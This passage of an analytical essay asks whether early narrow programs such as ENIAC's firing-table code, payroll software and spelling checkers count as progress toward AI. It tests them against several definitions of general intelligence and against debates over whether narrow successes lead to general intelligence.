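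*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds in between. A "competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at least at the 90th, and a "virtuoso" system at least at the 99th. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, is a narrow virtuoso system. Morris and colleagues rated the general systems of about 2024 only as "emerging AGI", one level below competent.

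Morris and colleagues reportedly put calculator software at Level 0. A firing-table program is calculator software for one kind of sum, so it would also be at Level 0 because it isn't AI, and payroll presumably would be too. Yet ENIAC computed a trajectory faster than any person alive, so on performance alone its program looks like a narrow system at Level 5, the top level. Performance can't explain the lower placement, so the scheme needs a separate way to decide what counts as AI.

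The same table reportedly lists spelling and grammar checkers as narrow AI. If so, the word processor is the only one of the three programs to qualify, and it does so through these features. The label is hard to defend for the simplest spelling checkers, which compare words with a list and are no more complicated than a payroll program, but it makes more sense for grammar checkers.

The percentiles also require a group of people to compare the machine with. Hardly anyone has calculated firing tables by hand since the 1950s, so the 90th percentile of skilled adults is no longer meaningful for that task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that it isn't clear how percentiles translate into levels. It also notes that there is no procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that devised the scheme. However,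 having several levels makes it harder to move the goalposts, because there is no single threshold to change.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise Morris and colleagues for recognising only narrow and general systems, and propose five levels of generality based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are. Early programs would gain little from the additional levels, since a payroll program that also prints tax forms does two tasks instead of one but is still at the bottom.

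### How efficiently a system learns

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks counting tasks is the wrong way to measure intelligence, however many tasks are counted. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The same doesn't follow for a program like Deep Blue, so in his view people who complain of an AI effect confuse the programmers' intelligence with the program it produced.

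Developers can give a machine skill at a task by building in their own knowledge of it, or by supplying so much training data that the data covers nearly every situation the machine will face. Chollet's example of the second method is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice, though only in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

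Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Simplified a little, his formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [*ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* ÷ (*P* + *E*)]

- *ω* is the value we place on the task, and *θ* is the level of skill that counts as having learned it.
- *C* is one possible course of training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum (Σ) covers only the courses after which the system reaches the required skill.
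- *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, measures how far the task goes beyond what the system has seen.
- *P*, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system had before training.
- *E*, for experience, is the useful new information that it received during training.

The last three quantities depend on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses have high complexity because the shortest way to describe them is usually to list them all.

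Generalisation difficulty (*GD*) is the least obvious of the three. Chollet gives an example with points on a line, where −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. *GD* measures how much is missing from the simplest program that fits the past data when it has to handle future data.

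In an invented example, the shortest good solution to a task is 1,000 bits long. A learner starts with 200 of those bits, so *P* is 0.2, and training supplies the other 800, so *E* is 0.8. The simplest program that fits the training examples, combined with what the learner had at the start, leaves 400 bits of the solution unexplained, so *GD* is 0.4. The fraction in the formula is 0.4 ÷ 1.0, or 0.4. A slower learner that has to see much of the same information again might have an *E* of 1.8, which lowers the fraction to 0.4 ÷ 2.0, or 0.2.

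The firing-table program starts with the whole solution, so its *P* is 1, its *E* is 0 and its *GD* is 0. Its score is therefore 0 ÷ 1, or zero, and making it faster wouldn't change that. A new gun changes the program's inputs, but Chollet doesn't count handling them as generalising, just as he doesn't say that a sorting program proved to sort every list "generalises" to a new one.

Payroll software also scores zero. If the government introduces a new tax, a clerk can read the notice and start deducting it, but someone has to rewrite the program. The spelling checker does a little better, since a user can add a word to its list. But a checker with "blockchain" added this way will still mark "blockchains" as a mistake, because it has only stored the word.

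ENIAC took on new tasks all the time, but only with its coders' help. ENIAC and its coders together were good at acquiring skills, but none of that skill acquisition can be credited to the machine, because it all depended on the coders' work.

The main weakness of Chollet's formula is that nobody can calculate it. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task, so Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles as a practical substitute. He also leaves us to decide which tasks matter and how much, and he doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

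Some people will also object that this formula rates two systems as equally intelligent if they learn equally efficiently, even if one already knows medicine and the other knows nothing. That is reasonable for comparing minds, since we don't call a child stupid for not having been to medical school. But it is less reasonable as the only measure of progress in AI, because a machine that can diagnose illness is an achievement however inefficiently it learned.

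### Success across all computable environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they went through definitions by psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*, *π*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

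- *π* is the agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions.
- *μ* is an environment, which gives the agent information and rewards in return for its actions.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. (It has nothing to do with Chollet's *E*.)
- *V*(*μ*, *π*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
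- *K*(*μ*) is the algorithmic complexity of the environment in bits.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One of their example environments is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

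Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight so that agents that apply Occam's razor would do well on average. Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next, but the examiners would mark that wrong.

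A system that does only one complicated thing therefore scores almost nothing, even if it does it perfectly. Suppose one agent wins half the possible reward in a game that takes 3 bits to describe. That adds 0.5 × 2⁻³, or 0.0625, to its score. A specialist that wins the full reward in a 20-bit game adds only 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, so the first agent gains 65,536 times as much.

Legg and Hutter draw the same conclusion about Deep Blue. Chess takes a long description, and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. They compare it with a basic learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever has worked best. This learner would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but its universal intelligence is higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

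Under the formula, the firing-table program would score well in an environment that rewards correct firing tables. If that environment took 500 bits to describe, which is probably too few, its weight would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. The payroll environment has a longer description because tax law has many exceptions, and the spelling checker's has to include a whole dictionary. So the more detail a job involves, the less doing it well adds to a program's score. The three programs would also earn some reward in environments that give it regardless of what the agent does, but so would an agent that acted at random.

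The formula has the same practical defect as Chollet's, because *K* can't be computed. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that it is only a theoretical definition and isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter knew this, and argued that people should define something properly before looking for good tests of it.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. An agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. The score also depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer on which we measure program length. Legg and Hutter reply that switching to a different machine changes *K* by no more than a fixed amount, which should be small for any reasonable choice. But because *K* is in the exponent,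 a difference of only ten bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, which could reverse the ranking of two agents.

It is also unclear how well a person would score on a universal scale. Legg and Hutter admit that much of the human brain is devoted to processing information from the senses, and that people might not score much higher than some learning programs. Chollet takes this as a reason to reject such a scale. He argues that we can measure intelligence only over tasks that matter to people, because those are the only ones we know how to choose.

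### Coverage of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues instead define AGI by comparison with people, as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this standard into ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on mental test results. Hendrycks's co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, so people who disagree about a lot else support the definition.

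Each ability is worth 10 per cent and divides into smaller parts with their own weights. Arithmetic is worth 2 per cent of the total and English usage 3 per cent. The last column of the table is a rough guess at what the three early programs could score, since Hendrycks and colleagues tested only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | What an early program might earn |
|---|---|---|---|
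| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Nothing |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | Part of the 3% for English usage (spelling checker) |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Part of the 2% for arithmetic (firing tables, payroll) |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Nothing |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Little or nothing |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% | Part of the 3% for exact recall (payroll, word processor) |
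| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% | Nothing |
| Seeing | 0% | 4% | Nothing |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% | Nothing |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | 1% for sums (firing tables, payroll), 1% for copying text (word processor) |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **A few per cent at most** |

These guesses are generous. Some of the arithmetic questions are word problems, such as how many pens Janet has after buying six bags of nine, and ENIAC couldn't read them. A strict marker would give all three programs zero because they can't take the test.

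GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage because it didn't retain new information from one day to the next as a person does. IBM's magnetic-tape typewriter of 1964 could exactly reproduce a letter typed a week earlier. If the criterion is taken literally, the typewriter beats GPT-5 at exact recall, but it could not understand the letter or use it for anything except typing it out again. Tests designed for humans don't need to separate recall from understanding, since a person who can recite a shopping list nearly always knows what it is for.

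In a chapter for the OECD, Ernest Davis warns that human tests can give misleading results when the candidate is a machine, because people developed them to tell human beings apart or to decide whether someone is fit for a job or a course. Chollet adds that programmers can solve a type of test question themselves and write the solution into a program. Thomas Evans did this in the 1960s with ANALOGY, which answered the geometric puzzles found in intelligence tests and could do nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid the difficulty by testing many abilities, including some so basic that nearly every adult has them. They also describe tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so examiners can reword the questions or use new ones.

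Their total is harder to defend than their list. It is a simple average, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that this lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because one of its scores is zero. The total also depends on the weights. If storing memories were worth 30 per cent and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70 equally, GPT-5 would get about 44 per cent instead of 57.

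Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of this. They say that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but had no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, which fits poorly with adding the scores together.

Chollet would also object to some of the abilities. He thinks a test of general intelligence should leave out reading, writing and other things people learn at school, because an efficient learner can pick those up. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on DeepMind's levels, finds by contrast that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. It proposes another list of abilities.

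### What the criteria imply for premise 3

| Criterion | Firing tables | Payroll | Word processor with spelling checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of paid work (Nilsson) | Counts | Counts | Counts in part |
| Performance and generality (Morris and colleagues) | Probably "no AI" | Probably "no AI" | Perhaps narrow AI, for the checker |
| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | Zero | Zero | Practically zero |
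| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Coverage of human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 0 to 3% | A few per cent at most | A few per cent at most |

Premise 3 is true of the ballistics, payroll and word-processing programs only if progress means taking over paid work. A defender of the premise can choose that criterion, and it isn't unusual, since OpenAI defines AGI in a similar way. But anyone who counts the payroll program for this reason should also count the photocopier, and will have trouble explaining why the tractor shouldn't count too.

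Researchers devised the other criteria after these early computers, but had no particular reason to bias them against payroll programs. Most were reacting to programs like Deep Blue that did one thing very well. Chollet's and Legg and Hutter's formulas would also give almost no credit to many later programs that everyone calls AI. The Logic Theorist scores very low on both, because Newell and Simon built in its rules and it could only prove theorems. So a defender of the early milestones can fairly say that if the Logic Theorist was progress, these formulas don't fully measure it.

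Judging machines by the share of human abilities they cover lets the defender make a more modest claim. A machine that scores 2 per cent has made some progress over one that scores zero, and premise 3 doesn't specify an amount. But this criterion gives no extra credit for exceeding human ability. ENIAC could already do sums faster than any person, so every faster computer since then would get the same score for arithmetic. By this criterion, the early milestones were a small step in the 1940s and 1950s, and decades of improvements to payroll software added no further progress.

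All five criteria measure what a machine can do or learn, so they can't show what its builders learned from making it or whether narrow programs later helped people build general ones.

### Whether AGI is a sensible goal

Several of these criteria treat human-level or general intelligence as the goal, which some researchers consider a mistake. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. In their view, evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people don't notice what they can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computer programs play far better, so they consider him good at chess only by human standards.

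Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain is general because it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and that within the limits of a real brain and lifetime they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

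People can't solve most logically possible problems, but most of those problems interest no one. Even if human intelligence is considered narrow for this reason, a clerk could still learn to drive, cook or speak Swedish, and a payroll program couldn't.

Goldfeder and colleagues also examine the definitions, and say that a useful one must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. In their view, each of the popular definitions fails at least one of these requirements. They argue that the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is inconsistent because it calls human abilities general, and that Legg and Hutter's isn't feasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. OpenAI's definition appears twice in their table, once credited to Morris and colleagues. It fails for inconsistency in one row, and in the other because nobody could finish testing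 a system on the ever-growing list of economically valuable tasks.

The feasibility objection to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is weaker than it seems. It relies partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that no method beats all others when every possible problem counts equally, but Legg and Hutter give much more weight to simple problems. A scale can also be useful even if a perfect score is unattainable, just as thermometers work although nothing can be cooled to absolute zero.

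In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to outperform people at any important human task and can also do tasks that people cannot. They expect specialised systems to beat general ones because focusing on fewer tasks allows a system to do them better. Their proposed measure is how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. The three early programs fail it for much the same reason that they fail Chollet's, even though they were highly specialised and outdid people at part of their work.

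Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to giving the field a single goal. They argue that the term AGI gives a false impression of agreement among researchers who want quite different things. They also think that a vague goal leads to bad science, because almost any result can later seem to support it. They criticise universal intelligence for presenting a choice of values as a technical matter, and economic definitions for reducing scientific and social questions to money. They are also wary of ARC-AGI, which they expect to encourage researchers to chase top scores.

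These criticisms of the definitions are fair, and the table of verdicts supports them, since five serious attempts to measure roughly the same thing give results ranging from full credit to none. But disagreement about a goal doesn't prove that it is a bad one. People also disagree about what health is, and doctors can still tell that some patients are getting better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that contested ideas such as privacy and fairness can be useful, but they object to letting one contested idea direct a whole field.

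They would rather have researchers pursue many specific goals and say whom each one is meant to benefit. By that standard the firing-table program did very well, since the Army needed tables and the machine produced them. But premise 3 would then fail for a reason unrelated to ballistics or payroll, because there would be no single goal for early computers to have moved toward.

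## Whether narrow successes lie on a path to general intelligence

Suppose researchers agreed on one goal, such as a machine that matches people across most kinds of mental work. A payroll program might have almost none of that ability and still be an early step toward it. That depends on whether work on such narrow programs can eventually lead to general intelligence, which people have disagreed about since the 1960s.

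### The case for continuity

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, pictures human abilities as a landscape that computer performance is slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, chess and theorem proving are foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are peaks. He writes that the water reached the lowlands about fifty years earlier, driving out human calculators and record clerks, and had since reached the foothills. On this view, ballistics and bookkeeping were the first tasks that rising computer performance reached.

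Moravec expects computers to keep matching more human abilities because a computer is a universal machine. With the right program and enough time and memory, it can do whatever any other computer can do. People are good at what their ancestors needed to survive and poor at most other things, but a computer has the same potential for every task. That potential becomes ability only when someone writes the right program. A computer that ran a payroll could also have translated Russian if anyone had known how to program it to, but writing the payroll program didn't make the translation program any easier to write.

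In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik writes that he used to think AI programs were "just a bunch of hacks" and had little to do with real intelligence. After learning some cognitive science, he came to see the brain as a collection of procedures that look just as dumb up close. He concluded that narrow programs and brains differ in degree rather than kind, and that general AI could come from a lot of narrow work if people join the parts in the right way. He also expects half-finished versions of general AI to be useful, because people and narrow programs can fill the gaps.

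Tomasik applies a similar idea to people who use software. On a scale where ordinary human intelligence is 1 and a machine that can design smarter machines is 2, he thinks "dumb" software tools take us to 1.1, then 1.2, then 1.3. Payroll programs and word processors fit this scale well. But the scale measures people together with their tools, so a printed table of logarithms would also move us up a little.

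The economist Robin Hanson, who once worked in AI, thinks intelligence consists of many tools, none of them fully general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he points out that in industry, education and biology, most of the value comes from a great many specific things, and most innovations are small. He suspects that people who expect a few simple principles to underlie intelligence are thinking of someone like John von Neumann and assuming he must have been better at five big things rather than 100,000 little ones.

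If intelligence takes 100,000 tools, a program that supplies one of them is a little progress. But a payroll program isn't quite the kind of tool Hanson has in mind. He says the brain uses many of its tools for each task, whereas a program that calculates wages can't help with anything else. Tomasik thinks the hard part is joining separate abilities into a system that can work out which one to use, and writing many more programs like payroll wouldn't solve that problem.

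### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

Feigenbaum and Feldman defined progress in *Computers and Thought* as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". The philosopher Dreyfus (1965) replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. A man who climbs 20 metres is indeed closer to the moon, by about one nineteen-millionth of the distance. But he can't climb past the top of the tree, so to get any further he has to climb down and try another method.

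In the 1950s, machine translation researchers built mechanical dictionaries that replaced the words of one language with those of another, and many of them thought a working translator was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked in the field, wrote in 1960 that they had solved many problems, "but just the simplest ones". His best-known example is a child who finds his toy box in the pen. A reader knows that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen, but a program with both meanings in its dictionary can't select the right one, and a bigger dictionary won't help. According to Dreyfus, five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation research in ten years.

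Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that any improvement in programs is a step along one line that ends in full intelligence. Dreyfus thought AI researchers made this mistake because they had succeeded at tasks with complete, explicit rules and expected the same methods to work on everything else. He was also unimpressed by programs like Clarkson's, which imitated investment officers. He thought working out the officer's rules took intelligence, but writing them into a program only showed that this part of the job was stereotyped. The same is true of payroll, whose rules were already written down.

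In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) lists as a fallacy the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. People had hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM had described its quiz-playing system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and others had called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step toward general intelligence. Mitchell agrees with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense, the background knowledge that people use without noticing it.

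Of her examples, Deep Blue and Watson contributed little to the design of today's general systems, but OpenAI built GPT-3's far more capable successors by broadly the same method. So it isn't always a fallacy to call a narrow success a first step, but it is a mistake to infer this from the success alone, without asking whether the method would also work on other tasks. It was already clear in 1946 that the firing-table program's method would only produce more firing tables.

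### Moravec's paradox

We also can't estimate how far machines have come by ranking tasks from easy to hard for people and seeing which ones machines can do, because what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and the reverse. Mitchell quotes Moravec's observation that it is fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Moravec attributes this to evolution, which has worked on the senses and movement for a billion years, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top. Seeing a page takes much more processing than doing long division on it, but we notice only the effort of the division.

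In a 1998 essay, Moravec estimates how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimates that matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

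| | Instructions per second, by Moravec's estimates |
|---|---|
| A person doing arithmetic | Less than 1 |
| The earliest electronic computers | A few thousand |
| One human retina | 1 billion |
| Deep Blue, on general tasks | 1 billion |
| Deep Blue, playing chess | Equivalent to 3 trillion |
| A whole human brain | 100 trillion |

The earliest electronic computers were thousands of times faster than a person at arithmetic but about 300,000 times too slow to replace one retina. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic first because people are so bad at it, and the size of their lead reflects human weakness more than how close the machines were to general intelligence. Deep Blue's victory is misleading in the same way, since without its chess chips Deep Blue had about as much computing power as a retina.

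These rough estimates assume that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and that speed matters most. In a comment published with the essay, Hanson objected that many AI researchers thought their programs were limited by how much knowledge they contained.

Moravec's landscape was meant to allow for the paradox, with arithmetic at the bottom and walking at the top. But machines haven't closely followed that order. In 2025 GPT-4.5 passed for human in five-minute typed conversations more often than real people did. Typed conversation is only part of dealing with other people, but it belongs on one of his highest peaks, and machines managed it before robots could match people at ordinary housework.

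### The ladder of generality

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe progress in computing as a ladder of generality. Each rung builds on the ones below it and reduces the work people must do to get a computer to perform a new task. This measure of progress does not depend on how impressive the tasks are.

| Rung | What a new task requires of people |
|---|---|
| Special-purpose hardware | Building or altering a machine |
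| Programmable computers | Setting up the same machine differently |
| Stored programs | Writing a program and loading it |
| Machine learning | Collecting examples for the machine to learn from |
| Deep learning | Collecting examples, with less work on deciding what the machine should look for |
| Pretrained models | Adapting an existing model, often with few examples |
| Instruction-tuned models | Describing the task in words |

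ENIAC's history fits the lower rungs well. By this measure, the 1948 rewiring that shortened its set-up time was progress, although the trajectories it computed were no better than before. Haigh reports that historians agree that the stored program was the most important single step toward modern computing. He adds that nobody has properly defined the term, and he separates it into three ideas with different histories, so this rung may be several.

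The progress toward generality was in building a machine that could run a firing-table program one day and a weather forecast the next, not in the firing-table program itself. Payroll and word-processing programs likewise used generality that computers already had. IBM's magnetic-tape typewriter, released in 1964, was built for one purpose, so it was less general than the stored-program computers that came well before it. The Army paid for ENIAC because it needed firing tables, so that application helped cause the progress without being part of it.

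This is a better case for early computing than the flood, because something did carry over from ballistics to other work. But it doesn't show how many rungs remain. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the founders of AI already had programmable computers and thought the remaining work might not take long. Several rungs later, people again say that only one more step is missing, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it may turn out to be more than one. According to a review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, the ladder helps explain why buying more chips isn't enough to speed up innovation and its spread through society.

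Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, as those of electricity did. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that this may be so at first but denies that it makes AI continuous with past technologies. A similar caution applies to the ladder. Language models depend on stored programs, but they aren't a more advanced kind of stored program in any sense that would make payroll software count as progress toward AI.

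### How far the early programs reached

If narrow successes lie on a path to general intelligence, some of what makes a program good at one task should help with another. The early AI programs are a fairer test of this than payroll programs, because their designers wanted to use them to understand thinking in general. Newell, Shaw and Simon hoped to learn from the Logic Theorist how to solve difficult problems, including playing chess, discovering scientific laws and understanding English prose.

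Dreyfus reports that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems it was given. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in less than five minutes, without the rules of thumb that were supposed to resemble human thinking. Those rules were unnecessary even for logic of this kind, so the Logic Theorist's success was poor evidence that they would be enough for chess or English. Herbert Gelernter, who designed a geometry program, predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. According to Dreyfus, the prediction had failed by 1965.

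Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), was an attempt to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge of any particular problem. Newell and Simon explained its method with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school:

1. He compares what he has with what he wants. The difference is one of distance.
2. He looks for something that reduces distance, and thinks of his car.
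3. The car won't start, so getting it to start becomes a new goal.
4. It needs a battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so he has to contact the shop.

GPS worked through puzzles in this way. In one, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. By 1969 researchers had tried GPS on eleven kinds of problem with the same search procedure, which makes it much more general than a payroll program.

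For each new problem, though, people had to tell GPS what the objects were, which moves it could make and which differences each move would reduce. In the nursery-school example, they would have to tell it that cars reduce distance and that batteries make cars start, so most of the common sense came from them. GPS also learned nothing from its successes, so solving the missionaries puzzle made it no better at logic. In 1962 Newell examined the difficulties of organising such programs and admitted that most of them remained at least partly unsolved.

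So the method transferred to some extent, but people had to supply the knowledge every time. Dreyfus had a point when he said that AI researchers were mistaking success at well-defined problems for progress on the rest.

### One model for many tasks

Later systems could learn more of what they needed. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned dozens of Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, without anyone adapting it to each game. But it had to learn every game from scratch, so skill at one didn't help with the next. Tomasik points out that it did worse than people at *Ms. Pac-Man* and scored nothing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game that requires a lot of exploring before any reward. In 2021 Mitchell still described transfer, the ability to apply what a machine has learned to new situations, as an open problem.

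A language model can handle many tasks without being rebuilt for each one. Developers train one large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and then train it further to follow instructions. A user can then ask it to translate a letter, find the mistake in "The invoice for the chairs were late", and explain a new tax.

GPT-4 scored above zero on six of the ten human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, and GPT-5 scored above zero on nine.

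Mathematical competitions show the change from special to general systems more directly. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language. In 2025 a version of Gemini, its general model, reached gold-medal standard working from the problems in ordinary language. The company had given it extra training and a collection of good solutions, so the result didn't come purely from skills learned elsewhere. Still, the same kind of model can also write letters, whereas the Logic Theorist only proved theorems in logic.

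Chollet's objection still needs an answer, because if the training text covers nearly everything people do, a model's breadth could be thousands of narrow skills in one network. The games in ARC-AGI-3 partly test this, since players have to work out for themselves what to do. The best models improved a great deal at these games during 2026. The most likely explanation is that they have some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, unless their developers trained them on many similar games.

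Language models didn't gain abilities in the same order as earlier machines. In OpenAI's 2020 tests, GPT-3 could write passable news articles but got only 29 per cent of two-digit multiplications and fewer than 10 per cent of five-digit additions right. ENIAC could add ten-digit numbers in 1946. If routine arithmetic were an early stage on a single path of development, a machine that could write articles should already have been able to do it.

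Developers now often let a model use a calculator or write a small program when it needs an exact answer. This is close to what Tomasik meant by joining narrow parts together. A firing-table program would fit most naturally into a general system this way, as a tool that the system uses much as the Army did.

### Whether the breadth vindicates continuity

Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do. He called everyday language "totally intractable" for them and expected good chess to remain out of reach. He thought significant progress in these areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". But Deep Blue ran on a digital computer, and language models do too. Moravec was right that the same type of machine that replaced the clerks could go on to do tasks that are much harder for computers.

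Hubert Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, who had wondered whether anyone could design a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose parts did not each have a simple, easily described function. This describes a neural network fairly well, except that engineers built it by writing a different kind of program for an ordinary computer. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart divided AI into a school that used logic and a school that used statistics. Language models come from the statistical school, while early programs such as the Logic Theorist and GPS came from the logical one.

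Both kinds of program ran on the IBM 704 in the 1950s. Alex Bernstein's chess program used one, as did a 1958 demonstration of Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple neural network. As Mitchell recounts, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a machine that could walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence. This was a very bad case of first-step thinking, and by 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown how little a simple perceptron could do. Yet the perceptron, unlike Bernstein's program, turned out to be an ancestor of today's language models. Nobody could have predicted this from what the two programs achieved at the time, since neither did anything very well.

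There is therefore some continuity of the kind Tomasik describes. He calls neural networks an elaborated form of logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a case and turns the total into a probability. He also lists the stages by which researchers improved on the perceptron. But the firing-table and payroll programs weren't part of that development. They didn't learn from examples, and no amount of improving them would have produced a neural network.

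Hanson said in 2019 that examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. Language models are a good candidate, since one method now does work that used to need separate programs for translation, grammar checking and answering questions. He could reply that the method depended on many smaller inventions, and that a trained network may contain a huge number of partly general tools. If so, he may be right about what intelligence is made of. But even then, training produces those tools together from text, so people didn't have to build each one separately, the way they built the payroll program.

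## What ordinary computing contributed to later AI

Payroll programs may have helped people build language models, even though language models didn't develop from them. The criteria of progress measure how closely one thing resembles another, but something can also be progress toward a later development because it helps bring it about. Defenders of the early milestones can therefore argue that AI would have come later, or in another form, if nobody had computerised ledgers, without claiming that keeping ledgers took intelligence.

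Work passes this counterfactual test only if it reached AI researchers in some way, as money, machines, methods or data, and nobody else was about to supply the same thing. Suppose the Army's money for firing tables produced an electronic computer in 1946, and other buyers would have paid for one by 1950. The firing tables then brought AI forward by at most four years, no matter how many later machines descend from ENIAC. Historians can document the first condition from records, but they always have to guess to some extent about the second.

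### Firing tables and the first computers

The route from firing tables to the first successful AI program, the Logic Theorist, is short and well documented. The Army paid for ENIAC to get firing tables, and von Neumann's 1945 report described the machine that the same engineers planned to build next, which would keep its program in a fast memory, coded as numbers. Newell, Simon and Shaw programmed the Logic Theorist largely at the RAND Corporation, on a computer called the Johnniac. According to the National Research Council, the Air Force paid for the Johnniac, which was named after von Neumann. The arrival of programmable computers also stimulated the Dartmouth proposal, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

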